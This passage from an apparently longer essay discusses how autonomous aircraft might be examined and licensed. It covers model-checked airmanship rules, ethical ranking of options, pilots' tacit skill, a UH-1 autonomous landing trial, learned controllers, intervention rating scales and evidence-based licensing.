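□((B objectIsApproaching ∧ B intention(right)) → B direction(right))

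One formula requires that if the Executive believes an approaching object intends to turn right, it must also believe that its own direction is to the right. The other two require it to go left if the other aircraft intends to turn left, and to follow the rule and go right if the other aircraft's intention is unknown. The Executive satisfied all three formulas and still passed the checks for turns near an aerodrome and for taxi clearance.

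In the printed version, the plan for a left-turning aircraft stores the belief *intention(turnLeft)*, but the formula above checks for *intention(right)*. If the program stored *intention(turnRight)*, the formula's condition would never be true and any agent would pass. The mismatch is probably just a shortened name in the paper, but an assessor would need to confirm this.

The new agent is a real improvement because it avoids a collision that the old one would have flown into, but it has hardly more judgment. It receives one of three reports and looks up the matching turn. The difficult part, deciding that a dropped wing means a turn, happens in the sensor unit, which the model checker doesn't examine.

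A pilot would know that a gust can also make a wing drop. Suppose the other aircraft's wing drops in turbulence and the Executive turns left. The other pilot then levels the wings and obeys the rule by turning right, which takes both aircraft to the same side again. The exception has then caused the danger it was meant to avoid. At a closing speed of 300 knots, two aircraft 20,000 feet apart have about 40 seconds before they meet, so a pilot could spend a few seconds watching whether the bank develops into a turn. The three formulas don't include the option of waiting. They also leave out one benefit of the rule, that each pilot can predict what the other will do.

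Webster and colleagues had a more general idea in the same paper. They noticed that a rule of the form "in situation A do B" usually has an unstated ending, "unless doing B is likely to lead to some serious problem". One could write the head-on rule this way:

□((B headOn ∧ ¬B rightTurnDangerous) → B direction(right))

This formula covers the dropped wing, and also a third aircraft or a mountain on the right. However, an agent that always believed right turns were dangerous would satisfy it too, and could ignore the rule on every flight. The assessor would need a second requirement for when the agent may hold that belief, and writing it takes the same judgment that the formula left out. The group avoided this problem by choosing one specific exception that it could check, in effect adding a useful rule to the rulebook.

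### The fifteen airmanship properties

By 2014 Webster and colleagues had fifteen airmanship requirements, which they say came from interviews with experts. They present the list as a sample.

| What the requirement asks for | Number of formulas | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to air traffic control, other aircraft, weather and airspace, fuel, position, route, and the aircraft's condition | 7 | The agent keeps polling the subsystem concerned |
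| A fuel check before taxiing, cruising and approaching to land | 3 | The agent has some belief about the fuel level |
| A new route when airspace closes | 2 | The agent eventually diverts |
| Effort to complete the mission | 1 | The agent ends up holding the goal until it believes the mission is complete |
| No further effort afterwards | 1 | The agent eventually drops the goal for good |
| Deletion of old fuel readings | 1 | No reading stays in memory for ever |

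The last of these is the formula that exposed the Executive's memory error, and it appears in a different part of the paper from the other fourteen.

The seven attention formulas have nearly the same form. For air traffic control it is:

□◇ B polled(atc)

The combination □◇ means "again and again, without end", so at every moment there must be a later one at which the agent believes it has asked the air traffic control subsystem for news. The formula is meant to capture the requirement that the commander pay attention to instructions from air traffic control. However, an agent that kept asking but ignored an instruction to descend would still satisfy it. The formula also sets no limit on the time between polls, so an agent that never polled in flight but did so endlessly after parking would pass.

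The formula for other aircraft applies only while the Executive is cruising or avoiding a collision. Webster and colleagues explain that the Executive doesn't poll the collision sensor in other phases because it uses the sensor only when airborne. But they list take-off and the approach to an aerodrome as separate phases, and an aircraft on approach is airborne. The experts required watching for other aircraft "during flight". The Executive passed even though it doesn't poll the sensor on approach, where other aircraft gather. A student pilot who stopped looking out at that stage would do badly in the practical test.

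These formulas still have some value because they establish that the agent could notice something, which it has to do before it can respond well. A program that got stuck in a loop and stopped reading its sensors in mid-flight would fail them.

The fuel checks are similarly weak. When the Executive tells the Planner to start a route, it must hold a belief about the fuel level, but the check would pass even if that level were zero. The repair looks fairly simple, because the agent already stores how much fuel each route needs. In the list of beliefs that the group printed while tracing the memory error, the fuel level is 200 and the fuel figure for the cruise route is 100. A plan could add a belief that there is enough fuel whenever the level covers the route and a reserve, and the formula could then require that belief. The Planner also receives the fuel level when the Executive requests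 a route, so the group may have relied on the Planner to reject impossible routes. Somebody would still have to choose the reserve, and a good pilot carries more when the forecast is doubtful or the nearest alternative airport is far away.

The two diversion formulas show how an analyst can strengthen a weak property. Both cover the requirement to re-plan any route affected by an airspace closure. For example, a flight information service might announce a smoke cloud five nautical miles in radius, reaching up to 10,000 feet. The first formula requires only that the agent eventually believe it has started a diversion. The second requires the agent to use the details of the closure to request a route from the Planner, receive one, and then order the Planner to carry it out. An agent that only recorded a diversion could therefore satisfy the first formula but not the second. Neither formula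 sets a deadline, so the aircraft could fly through the smoke, divert afterwards, and still satisfy both.

### The mission that the agent may not abandon

The formula for completing the mission is the hardest to reconcile with airmanship:

◇(B missionComplete R G completeMission)

G means the agent has a goal, and R requires the agent to keep it until it believes the mission is complete. The ◇ at the front lets the agent drop the goal for a while, but the agent must take it up again and keep it. If the Executive had an engine problem on the way to Sumburgh and landed safely at Inverness, it would still have to hold the goal of reaching Sumburgh.

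Pilots sometimes crash because they press on when they should have turned back. Under the FAA's standards, candidates must show that they can manage outside pressure to complete a flight, so a human examiner would treat the persistence this formula requires as a risk. Webster and colleagues say that the requirement is strict and that it may be better to let the Executive give up when the goal is impossible, but they chose not to permit that in this case. A pilot would also give up when the goal was still possible but too dangerous.

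The companion formula makes the agent stop trying once it has finished. The researchers note that this is almost too obvious to say about a human commander, but that such facts aren't obvious for software. They are right, and this is a good reason to write long lists of requirements, because an expert on flying may not think to mention something that every pilot does automatically.

None of the fifteen formulas tests the ability to break a rule for safety, although the paper names this as a possible part of airmanship. Even the left turn from 2011 is missing. The formulas cover a pilot's routine good habits, which are only part of what the experts and the law expect.

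### Why every exception needs another

Letting the agent abandon the mission when continuing is unsafe would be an obvious improvement, but this exception needs its own exception for when the destination is closer and clear. Turning back may then be more dangerous than continuing, for example if the weather has closed in behind the aircraft. The second exception fails in turn if the destination's runway has just closed. In the left-turn example, the gust was likewise an exception to an exception.

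Any attempt to check airmanship by listing rules is open to the objection that, however many exceptions the analyst writes, a situation may arise in which the last one gives the wrong answer. A human pilot doesn't seem to work from such a list. Computer scientists have known about this difficulty with lists since the 1970s, when John McCarthy named it the qualification problem.

Certification has a similar weakness. Fisher and colleagues observe that current approaches often assume a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and that won't change during the system's life. If these assumptions hold, engineers can deal with the hazards one by one. They may not hold in complicated surroundings, and a component that keeps learning adds uncertainty about the system itself.

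Even an incomplete list of exceptions can test more situations than a pilot's flight test. An examiner can present only a few emergencies in a flight, whereas an analyst could check an agent against a thousand written exceptions, and the agent wouldn't forget any of them. But a pilot's good sense tends to carry over to new problems, while an agent that passes every listed exception may have no response to one that isn't on the list.

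Another reply to the regress is that each further exception applies more rarely, so the analyst can stop when the remaining cases are rare enough. If each layer of exceptions gave the wrong answer in one in twenty of the situations it covers, the agent would go wrong in one situation in 8,000 after three layers and in fewer than one in a billion after seven. But the constant one-in-twenty rate is only an assumption, and seven layers would be a lot to write if each exception had several of its own. The remaining situations would also be the strangest ones, which the analyst knows least about.

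I think the reply works better for some hazards than others. Encounters between two aircraft involve a limited number of positions, speeds and turns, so a patient analyst might cover them well. After damage like that on the Qantas flight, faults can combine in far too many ways for the analyst to cover.

### Ranking the rules

Designers can also tell the agent which rules matter most instead of listing exceptions. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes such an agent, written in Ethan, an extension of the Gwendolen programming language. The agent normally uses plans that comply with the Rules of the Air. If it has no suitable plan, or has tried one that didn't work, it requests new options from a separate planner. The planner labels each option with the concerns it may violate, such as "do not collide with people", and the agent picks the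 least bad option.

Every concern has a rank, and a higher number means a worse violation. To compare two options, the agent finds the highest rank at which they violate different numbers of concerns, and prefers the option with fewer violations at that rank. One violation at rank 4 is therefore worse than any number at rank 3.

The ranks can change with the phase of flight, because the same action may be harmless in one phase and dangerous in another. For example, moving ten metres to the left may not matter in the air but could injure somebody when the aircraft is on the ground.

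The researchers worked out three emergencies with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. The numbers in brackets are the ranks of the concerns each option may violate.

| Emergency | First choice | Other options, from better to worse |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail while the aircraft is lining up on the runway | Turn left over the runway lights (2, 1) | Turn right towards a member of staff (3, 1); continue towards a manned aircraft (4) |
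| An aircraft keeps coming head-on after a right turn | Turn left, against the rule (2) | Return to base (4); make an emergency landing (4, 3, 2) |
| Fuel is low and there is no safe landing site | Land on an empty public road (4, 2) | Land in a field with power lines (4, 3, 2, 1); land in a field with people (5, 2) |

In the second emergency, the other aircraft matches the left turn as well, so the agent returns to base, which works. It chooses this over an emergency landing because both risk one rank 4 violation, but the landing also risks a rank 3 violation.

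Dennis and colleagues then used the model checker on this emergency, letting the other aircraft appear or disappear at any point. They verified four formulas that together establish that whenever the agent's chosen option violates a concern, every other untried option violates something at least as serious. Each check took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states. In a later version of the work, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), the guarantee is only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

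A ranking answers the regress better than a longer list because it lets the agent choose between options that nobody has compared before, and the four formulas check the choice itself. A reviewer can also read the ranking and object to it, which they can't do with a human pilot's private priorities.

But the agent can rank an option only after the planner has labelled it, and labelling requires predicting the option's consequences, for example, that turning left would take the aircraft over the lights. In this study the researchers wrote the options and labels by hand for each emergency, so the circumstances were new to the agent but not to its programmers. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a partial solution, a robot with a "consequence engine" that estimates the likely outcomes of each action before a safety and ethics logic chooses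 between the actions. Such an engine could label options that nobody had written down, if its model of the world included whatever made them dangerous.

The ranking also accounts only for whether an option may violate a concern, not for how likely the violation is or how bad it would be. The agent would crash into power lines that supply a hospital to avoid a tiny risk of hitting someone at the edge of a field. It would also count landing among twenty people as the same single violation as landing near one. A pilot would consider both likelihood and severity, though would probably weigh them badly at times.

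### Who decides the order

A checker can confirm that the agent follows its ranking, but not that the ranking is right. The paper contains an accidental example in its printed program for the brake failure, where the ranks run the opposite way from the text, with 4 for damaging the agent's own aircraft and 1 for hitting a manned one. If higher numbers are worse, as the paper defines them, this agent would carry straight on into the manned aircraft. According to the text, it turned left, so the program is probably misprinted. But an agent with the reversed ranking could pass every check that it follows its policy.

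Even the intended order is open to argument. The researchers' general policy treats damage to other property as less serious than damage to the agent's own aircraft. For the brake failure, they reverse this and treat hitting the runway lights as worse. The paper doesn't explain why, though the reason may be that other aircraft need the lights. It says that the policy comes from outside the agent and that the designer must know all the phases of flight in advance. If two phases overlapped and the policy ranked a different concern in each, the agent might have no way to compare them.

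A regulator might try to settle the order by consulting pilots, passengers and people who live near airports. Dennis and Fisher (2024) don't believe that collecting stakeholders' values is enough to guarantee that such a system is correct, because some ethical dilemmas have no agreed answer. This seems right, but it is less of a problem for most of aviation. Few people would dispute that an aircraft should hit a runway light rather than a person. For harder choices, a published order that some people reject may be better than letting each manufacturer choose one privately.

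### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues combine these ideas in a three-layer framework. The reactions layer handles quick, low-level control, as an autopilot does. The rules layer applies written requirements, such as the Rules of the Air, in normal situations. The principles layer handles unexpected situations that no rule covers, or where the agent has to consider breaking a rule. They give airmanship as an example of what belongs in this layer. The principles are abstract, are often ranked by priority, and don't prescribe particular actions.

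One example involves a geofence, a virtual boundary that an unmanned aircraft must not cross. If the aircraft is going to crash, it is better to tell air traffic control and cross the boundary into an unpopulated area than to obey the geofence and crash in a populated one. An agent could work this out from a principle of protecting people, without a special exception for geofences.

Separating the layers lets an assessor examine the rules layer strictly and keep the more uncertain questions in one place. However, the agent needs a way to decide when to switch from the rules to the principles. In Ethan, it switches only when it has no plan or has tried one that failed, which is too late for the left turn. When the other aircraft's wing drops, the agent still has a plan to turn right, and that plan hasn't failed yet. Ethan would turn right first and consider turning left only if the other aircraft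 kept coming, when there might be too little time.

The Qantas crew also had procedures that applied and hadn't failed, but departed from them because they doubted the underlying assumptions. Fisher and colleagues give a simpler example of what software can miss. A human pilot will notice if a wing comes off, even though no written rule requires pilots to check that the aircraft has two. A program will treat the missing wing as a fault only if its designers make it do so.

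A more sensitive trigger can cause more wrong departures from a rule than right ones, because situations that call for breaking a rule are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that one head-on encounter in 10,000 truly calls for a left turn. An agent recognises 99 per cent of these, but also misreads one ordinary encounter in 1,000. In a million encounters, it will rightly break the rule 99 times and wrongly break it about 1,000 times. This agent may be less safe than one that always turns right, although its detector sounds very accurate. An agent allowed to depart from a rule will therefore need a false-alarm rate well below the rate of real emergencies, unless a mistaken departure usually does little harm. This is a good argument for a cautious trigger like Ethan's, even if it sometimes acts late.

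Researchers have applied model checking to the principles layer, as the work on ranking shows, but Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing it when they surveyed verification methods. An examiner could start with pairs of scenarios that look alike at first. In one, the approaching aircraft drops a wing and turns left. In the other, a gust drops the aircraft's wing, but it then turns right as the rule requires. An agent that always follows the rule will fail the first, and one that reacts to every dropped wing will fail the second. If the examiner keeps the scenarios secret until the test, the manufacturer can't add a plan for each one.

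## Examining tacit skill

A pilot can explain why a dropped wing matters, so an examiner can build a scenario around it. But pilots can't explain everything they do well, so interviewing them to gather requirements, as the Liverpool group did for airmanship, reveals only what they can put into words. Some philosophers have doubted that rules could reproduce the rest. Even if they can, tacit skill makes a machine harder to examine, whether programmers wrote its rules or it learned from practice.

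### Polanyi's cyclist and the Dreyfus brothers' pilot

Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to topple steers into the fall. For a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of the turn has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the curve should be a quarter as tight. Almost no cyclists know this, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright.

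Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, applied a similar idea to pilots, chess players and people learning a language. Stuart Dreyfus was an operations researcher and his brother Hubert a philosopher, both at Berkeley, and the US Air Force paid for the work. They divided the path to mastery into five stages:

| Stage | How the person decides what to do | The pilot at this stage |
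|---|---|---|
| Novice | Applies rules to features anyone could recognise | Reads the instruments and moves the controls in response |
| Competence | Recognises patterns learned from examples, and applies guidelines to them | Notices that the aircraft is high on the approach or close to a stall |
| Proficiency | Sees which patterns matter for the present goal, and applies a memorised principle | Ignores the ground beyond the runway until a landing looks doubtful |
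| Expertise | Responds intuitively to the whole situation | Feels that he or she is flying, rather than operating an aeroplane |
| Mastery | Also stops monitoring the performance | Becomes absorbed in the flight |

On this account, people need rules while they are learning and drop them as they improve. The Executive would count as a beginner, even with perfect recall, because it looks up a plan for each event.

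### Whether rules can match an expert

The brothers' model supports the claim that experts don't follow rules. It doesn't show that a rule-based system can't match what experts achieve, because a machine can get the same result in a different way. For example, cyclists don't use Polanyi's formula for keeping their balance, but an engineer can, and riderless bicycles that balance by steering already exist.

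Chess was one of the brothers' three examples, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by combining hand-written rules for judging positions with very fast search. Costello and colleagues note that automatic systems can already land fast jets on the pitching deck of an aircraft carrier, which is one of the hardest things naval pilots learn. The brothers conceded that there was "no in-principle argument" that the brain couldn't store its patterns as abstract rules, and said only that there was no experimental evidence that it did.

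Improvisation is harder to examine. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023) covers 14 accidents in which the crew prevented a worse outcome. On United Airlines Flight 232, in 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had thought this so unlikely that nobody had written a procedure for it. The crew steered by giving the engines uneven power and reached a runway at Sioux City, where 185 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. Investigators later had other DC-10 pilots try flying this way in a simulator, and concluded that airlines couldn't train pilots to do it.

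Engineers could reproduce even this skill with a rule-based program, however. In 1995 NASA landed an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, using engine thrust alone, with the pilot choosing the flight path and the program controlling the throttles. But NASA wrote the rules after a crew had shown that someone might need them, so only people could have attempted the landing on the day of the accident.

An examiner can also require a result without knowing how an expert achieves it. The FAA's standards limit how far from the chosen point a candidate may touch down, but they don't specify how the landing should feel to the pilot. An analyst can write the same requirement in formal logic. Tacit skill hinders a formal check mainly when experts can't say in advance what a good result would be, as when they choose where to land in rough country.

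### Criticism of the five stages

The evidence for the model is thin. For flying, the brothers relied on interviews with pilots and on instruction manuals. They distrusted laboratory experiments. Their example was judges who followed official guidelines when they knew researchers were testing them, but relied on advice from attorneys and probation officers in real courtrooms. That is a fair warning about experiments, but interviews don't show whether experts use rules any better. If pilots can't explain how they fly, their impression that they aren't following rules isn't good evidence either.

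The brothers also cite an experiment in which people had to work out which cards or envelopes to turn over to test a rule. With envelopes and stamps, 22 of 24 people got it right, but only 7 of the same 24 did when the problem used arbitrary symbols. This shows that people reason better about familiar things, but hardly that they reason without rules, since the 22 had applied one correctly.

In 2009 the psychologists Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy argued that the Dreyfus account of intuition has empirical weaknesses, and proposed instead that experts recognise patterns stored in memory. Strong chess players also calculate several moves ahead, which fits badly with the idea that analysis fades as skill grows.

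The top stage is an odd fit for airline flying in particular. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues interviewed 21 airline pilots for NASA, and the behaviours the pilots reported included monitoring their own workload and limits. An airline would probably worry about a captain who had stopped doing this. The model may be a better description of how flying well feels than of what makes a flight safe.

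### What pilots add on an ordinary flight

Hardly anyone counts the accidents that people prevent, unlike those they cause. Holbrook and colleagues cite estimates that human error contributes to up to 80 per cent of accidents, and an industry finding that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of flights. *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), from the pilots' union ALPA, combines figures like these in a thought exercise. From 2007 to 2016, jets worldwide made about 629,000 successful flights for every accident. If crews intervened on 20 per cent of those flights, there were about 126,000 flights with an intervention per accident. Dividing by 0.8, the assumed share of accidents involving human error, gives roughly 157,000 interventions for every accident to which human error contributed.

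Nobody knows how many of the flights on which crews handled a malfunction would have crashed without them. A malfunction can be a serious hydraulic leak or a minor fault with a spare system still working. If one intervention in 1,000 prevented an accident, crews prevented about 157 accidents for each one that human error contributed to. If only one in a million did, they prevented fewer accidents than human error contributed to. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, which reports a joint NASA and FAA test in a Boeing 737 simulator, notes that there is little or no quantitative data on the accidents crews avert.

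There is better evidence that normal flights don't go as planned. Holbrook and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports. During the arrival, only 12.4 per cent stayed within 300 feet of the published altitude limits and one mile of the published route. The data don't show why, though many of the flights that deviated may have been avoiding storms. If an analyst turned the published arrival into a formula with the same tolerances, about seven in eight human flights would fail it. The analyst would need to find out why they deviated before holding an autonomous aircraft to that formula.

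According to the NASA interviews, pilots listen to radio calls between controllers and other aircraft, notice from a voice that another crew is stressed or inexperienced, and sense when the controls feel different from normal. They sometimes wait to act until they know more. Sarter and colleagues quote a pilot who listens in on the flight attendants' calls and learned that way of a passenger's medical problem before anyone had told the cockpit. Holbrook and colleagues found no method for systematically recording this kind of knowledge.

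*The contribution of pilots to resilience in normal operations* reports a 2024 questionnaire in which Billman, Hobbs and colleagues asked 90 Boeing 737 pilots about their most recent flight. About 21 per cent said it had not been a "textbook" flight and had needed more thought than following procedures. One pilot had been steady on the approach when air traffic control asked for more speed and a much faster descent, so the pilot partly retracted the flaps and switched off an autopilot mode. Sixty-four per cent had learned something useful by listening to the traffic ahead. One weakness of the sample is that 65 of the 90 pilots were check captains, a group with a response rate of only about 22 per cent. The researchers also wondered whether pilots are conscious enough of what they do to report it, and whether some were repeating ideas from their training.

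Written incident reports also miss some tacit skill. In *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Matthews (2025) used a small language model to search 254,126 reports from 1988 to 2024 for things that pilots and controllers did well. It found 146,517 examples of responding to a problem, 101,816 of learning from one, 48,359 of monitoring, and just 244 of anticipating. The model may have overlooked some, but people write these reports after something has gone wrong, so a pilot who avoided a problem by taking extra fuel has nothing to report.

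Pilots described much of this knowledge when asked, so it seems to be unrecorded rather than impossible to put into words. An assessor could collect it and turn some of it into requirements. Researchers at Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university, found that the industry still isn't gathering the right information. *Human Contributions to Safety Data Testbed Flight Simulation Study* (Fettrow, Stephens and colleagues, 2025) provides simulator data from filmed sessions so that others can try to measure what crews do.

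An autonomous aircraft may not need to copy all of a pilot's tacit skill. Billman and colleagues point out that adaptable people allow bad designs and procedures to survive. If pilots keep correcting for an arrival route that brings them in too high, redrawing the route would help more than teaching software to make the same correction.

### A helicopter that chose its own landing sites

The closest thing to a practical exam in tacit skill is a trial that Costello and colleagues analysed in 2020. To deliver supplies to US Marines, Aurora Flight Sciences had fitted a UH-1 helicopter with a laser scanner and a program that chose where to land. A qualified pilot on board could take over. The researchers judged the program by the checklist that Navy and Marine pilots use for unprepared landing sites: size, slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power. Its designers had programmed four of the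 six, and the flights did not test elevation or power.

| | Quantico, Virginia | Twentynine Palms, California |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | December 2017 to January 2018 | April to May 2018 |
| Flights | 6 | 15 |
| Autonomous landings | 33 | 46 |
| Who set up the sites | The test team | Marines on a field exercise |
| Obstacles | Equipment cases and a golf cart | Brush, sandbags and whatever else was there |
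| Standard | The limits in the contract | Whether the safety pilot agreed |
| Result | Would have passed | Unsuitable for the mission |

(The flight-by-flight figures for California actually add up to 47.)

At Quantico the helicopter met the contract's limits on every landing. It broke off one approach and flew its escape route when somebody drove a golf cart into the landing area. Its main fault was that it stopped searching as soon as it found a site that met the limits. It once picked a spot too close to a road and once too close to people on the ground, and the safety pilot moved it both times. On another flight the pilot took over to land nearer to senior officers waiting to see the aircraft.

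The desert went worse, although the program did very well in one respect. It landed in a full brownout, when the rotor blows up so much dust that the crew can't see the ground. But it also had these failures:

- On the first flight it accepted only two of four sites because of the vegetation. The safety pilot thought the helicopter could have landed in the rejected areas, with judgment and good crew coordination.
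- Marines had laid out sandbags on a dirt runway to show where to land, which is standard practice. The program treated the sandbags as obstacles and chose somewhere else, so the pilot took over and landed by the markers to refuel.
- On a flight to deliver water, it couldn't find an acceptable spot among the bushes, and the pilot had to land by hand.

Qualifying naval pilots depends largely on trust. Senior officers who do this work saw the results, and all agreed that the program couldn't make the decisions they reserve for a qualified pilot. Costello and colleagues concluded that the Navy would not clear the program for the mission.

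This is weaker evidence for the philosophers' objection than it may seem. The sandbags were a written convention that nobody had given the program. It stopped searching after finding a valid site because it had no way to score sites against each other, which the researchers recommend adding. It rejected many sites because its designers had set wide margins, such as a slope limit of 3 degrees for a helicopter that can manage 6. Programmers could fix all three problems with more rules. Judging bushes comes closest to tacit skill. The program ruled out anything taller than 11 inches, whereas a pilot can see that the rotor's downwash will blow a tumbleweed away. Pilots may find it hard to say exactly how they tell a harmless shrub from a dangerous one.

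The program was also a demonstrator, not meant for service, and the researchers judged none of its decisions unsafe. It mostly failed by refusing to land or by landing somewhere inconvenient, which matters to Marines who need water but would matter less to a regulator concerned with safety. Still, 79 landings without an unsafe decision rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a rate of unsafe decisions above about 4 per cent. A single safety pilot, who knew the program was flying, gave an opinion on every site. Without other pilots choosing spots at the same sites, it is hard to know how much of the disagreement came from the program's errors rather than that pilot's preferences.

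### Controllers that learn the skill

Costello and colleagues suggest training a future version on pictures so that it could accept a thin bush and reject a small rock. This is the machine-learning reply to Polanyi, that a program may be able to learn a skill from examples or practice, as a pilot does, even if nobody can write it down.

Earlier projects mostly tried to write down pilots' tacit skill. According to Forecast International's *AUSA 2025 and AI Piloting*, the US defence research agency DARPA began work in 1983 on a Pilot's Associate, meant to help with every decision in the cockpit. Its planners based it on five expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from specialists.

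Learned controllers have since flown very well. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a race in Abu Dhabi, using a single forward-facing camera and a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on large numbers of learned settings. The network sent commands straight to the motors, and nobody had to write out how a champion takes a corner. In May and June 2025 Centaur, a learned agent made by the German company Helsing, flew a Saab Gripen E fighter in practice combat beyond visual range, with a safety pilot on board. It faced a real aircraft on the last of three flights.

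These results are strong evidence against the idea that only people can have tacit skill, but they are less informative about choosing a landing site. A race has an obvious score, and a controller can practise it millions of times in simulation. For a landing, somebody would have to decide how to score a site that is safe but far from the people who need the water, and pilots find that judgment hard to state. A controller could instead learn by copying pilots' choices, but it would copy their lapses too.

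### Examining a controller that has no stated beliefs

Agent JPF can check the Executive because the Executive's program contains statements such as "the agent believes it is taxiing". A neural network trained to fly contains numbers, and no single number means that the aircraft is taxiing. An analyst therefore has no belief to use with the belief operator B in a formula, and no plan to read when something goes wrong.

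Some formal checking is still possible. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved properties of small neural networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The networks took in a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so the researchers could state exactly how a network must respond when that aircraft was far away and much slower. Stating such a requirement is much harder when the input is a camera image. To prove that a network never lands the aircraft on a rock, an analyst would first have to define a rock in terms of pixels, which means writing down the skill that the network was trained to supply.

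Designers can also divide the work between a learned component that judges whether a bush is harmless and a BDI agent that decides whether to land. The model checker could then examine the agent but, as with the dropped wing, it wouldn't cover the difficult judgment, which the learned component would make.

For that part, the assessor has to rely mainly on tests and statistics. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a controller makes a dangerous choice on fewer than one landing in 1,000, a test team needs about 3,000 landings without a dangerous choice, nearly 40 times as many landings as the UH-1 made. A simulator can provide them if its bushes and dust are realistic enough. If the controller is retrained, the team would have to repeat much of the work, since the old controller's good results may not carry over to the new one.

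The test landings must also resemble the real ones. The 33 successful landings at Quantico didn't reveal the problem with sandbags in California. Learned systems can also fail in ways that an examiner used to testing people wouldn't think to test for. Sarter and colleagues reproduce an example in which a neural network classified an apple as an iPod after researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on it, a mistake that an examiner wouldn't need to test for in a person who can recognise apples.

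Because tests will miss some failures, a learned controller probably also needs a run-time monitor, a separate program that checks it in flight and triggers a safe response when the controller reaches a limit. Costello and colleagues would use the landing checklist as the limit. A monitor can stop a dangerous landing without analyzing how the controller chose it, but it can't choose a better site.

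### Rating the machine as test pilots rate an aircraft

Test pilots already have a way to assess something that is hard to put into words. According to Costello and colleagues, designers in the 1920s and 1930s doubted that anyone could write objective standards for how an aircraft should feel to fly. The Cooper-Harper scale, published in its present form in 1969, largely solved the problem by asking pilots to judge the aircraft rather than explain how it feels. After a set task, the pilot answers up to three yes-or-no questions about whether the aircraft is controllable, whether adequate performance is possible with a tolerable workload, and whether the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. The answers lead to a rating from 1 (excellent) to 10 (the pilot will lose control at some point).

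Robert Joslin, a former military and FAA test pilot, proposed a similar scale for artificial intelligence in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). Existing scales rate the pilot and the aircraft together, so a skilful pilot can make up for a poor machine. Joslin's Pilot Intervention Rating Scale instead rates what happened each time the human had to step in:

| What the pilot's intervention avoided | With an existing procedure | With an improvised one |
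|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience only | 1 | 2 |
| Minor damage or minor injury | 3 | 4 |
| Major damage, serious injury or death | 5 | 6 |

The right-hand column is the most useful for examining tacit skill, because it records when the written procedures did not cover the situation and the pilot had to invent or adapt something. The evaluator also notes briefly what the system and the pilot did. Analysts might eventually draw new requirements from a collection of these notes and write them in logic.

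The scale measures danger much better than usefulness. None of the UH-1's decisions were unsafe, so most of the pilot's interventions would presumably score only 1 or 2, yet the officers unanimously rejected the aircraft. A cautious pilot will also step in more often than a relaxed one, and once the pilot has taken over, nobody can see what the machine would have done next. Joslin partly addresses these problems by requiring someone to check afterwards whether each intervention was appropriate. Replaying the situation in a simulator would help show what the machine would have done. Assessors should also be wary of averaging the scores, because a 6 isn't simply twice as bad as a 3.

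*Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* discusses a version of the Cooper-Harper scale adjusted for confidence in automation. It also tries to replace opinions about situational awareness, meaning an accurate picture of what is going on around the aircraft, with a measurement. Costello simulated 729 combinations of errors in radar and infrared readings and measured how far the combined estimate of an object's position was from its true position. An assessor could set a maximum for that distance. Situational awareness requires more than correct positions, though, and the program in the desert had the exact positions of the sandbags.

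Joslin bases the scale on Alan Turing's test, in which a questioner tries to tell a computer from a person by their answers. But a pilot sitting in the aircraft knows which one is flying. An assessor could get closer to Turing's idea by having several qualified pilots and the machine each choose a spot at the same hundred landing sites. Experienced officers would then grade the choices without knowing who had made them. The assessor should also count how often the pilots disagreed with each other, since it is unreasonable to expect the machine to agree with them more often than they agree among themselves.

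## Setting the limits of the licence and renewing it

If an agent chooses landing sites as well as experienced pilots in a test, that is evidence only for the terrain, weather and software tested. Its licence could therefore be limited to those conditions, much as a pilot's ratings limit which aircraft they may fly and in what conditions. A regulator would renew the licence mainly after a change in the software or the conditions the agent flies in.

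### Permission that follows the evidence

Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, set out such a scheme for the US military. They worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government. Under their scheme, a developer makes a series of cases, each with three parts:

- **Claim:** what the system will do, and in which conditions. An example is that it will not crash into obstacles.
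- **Evidence:** proofs about the design, test results and records of past operation.
- **Argument:** why the evidence supports the claim.

If an authority accepts the cases, it licenses the system for specified missions, environments and ways of operating, such as under close human supervision. The licence means there is enough assurance for the purpose, not that anyone has proved the system dependable beyond doubt.

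One of their examples is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route. If tests showed that its main weakness was wind, which pushes it off its path and spoils its speed estimates, its first licence would cover light wind over flat ground. It could then earn separate permissions for heavier wind and for terrain with trees, buildings or power lines. Holding both would not allow it to fly over such terrain in heavier wind, because an error of ten metres may be harmless over a field but disastrous between buildings. Permission for general use would come last.

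The drone's licence avoids Sivak and Schoettle's objection to graduated licensing because each wider permission needs its own evidence. But limits help only if failures follow a pattern. In a companion volume, Tate and colleagues describe a system that works 90 per cent of the time and fails unpredictably the rest, so no restriction on weather or terrain would make it safe.

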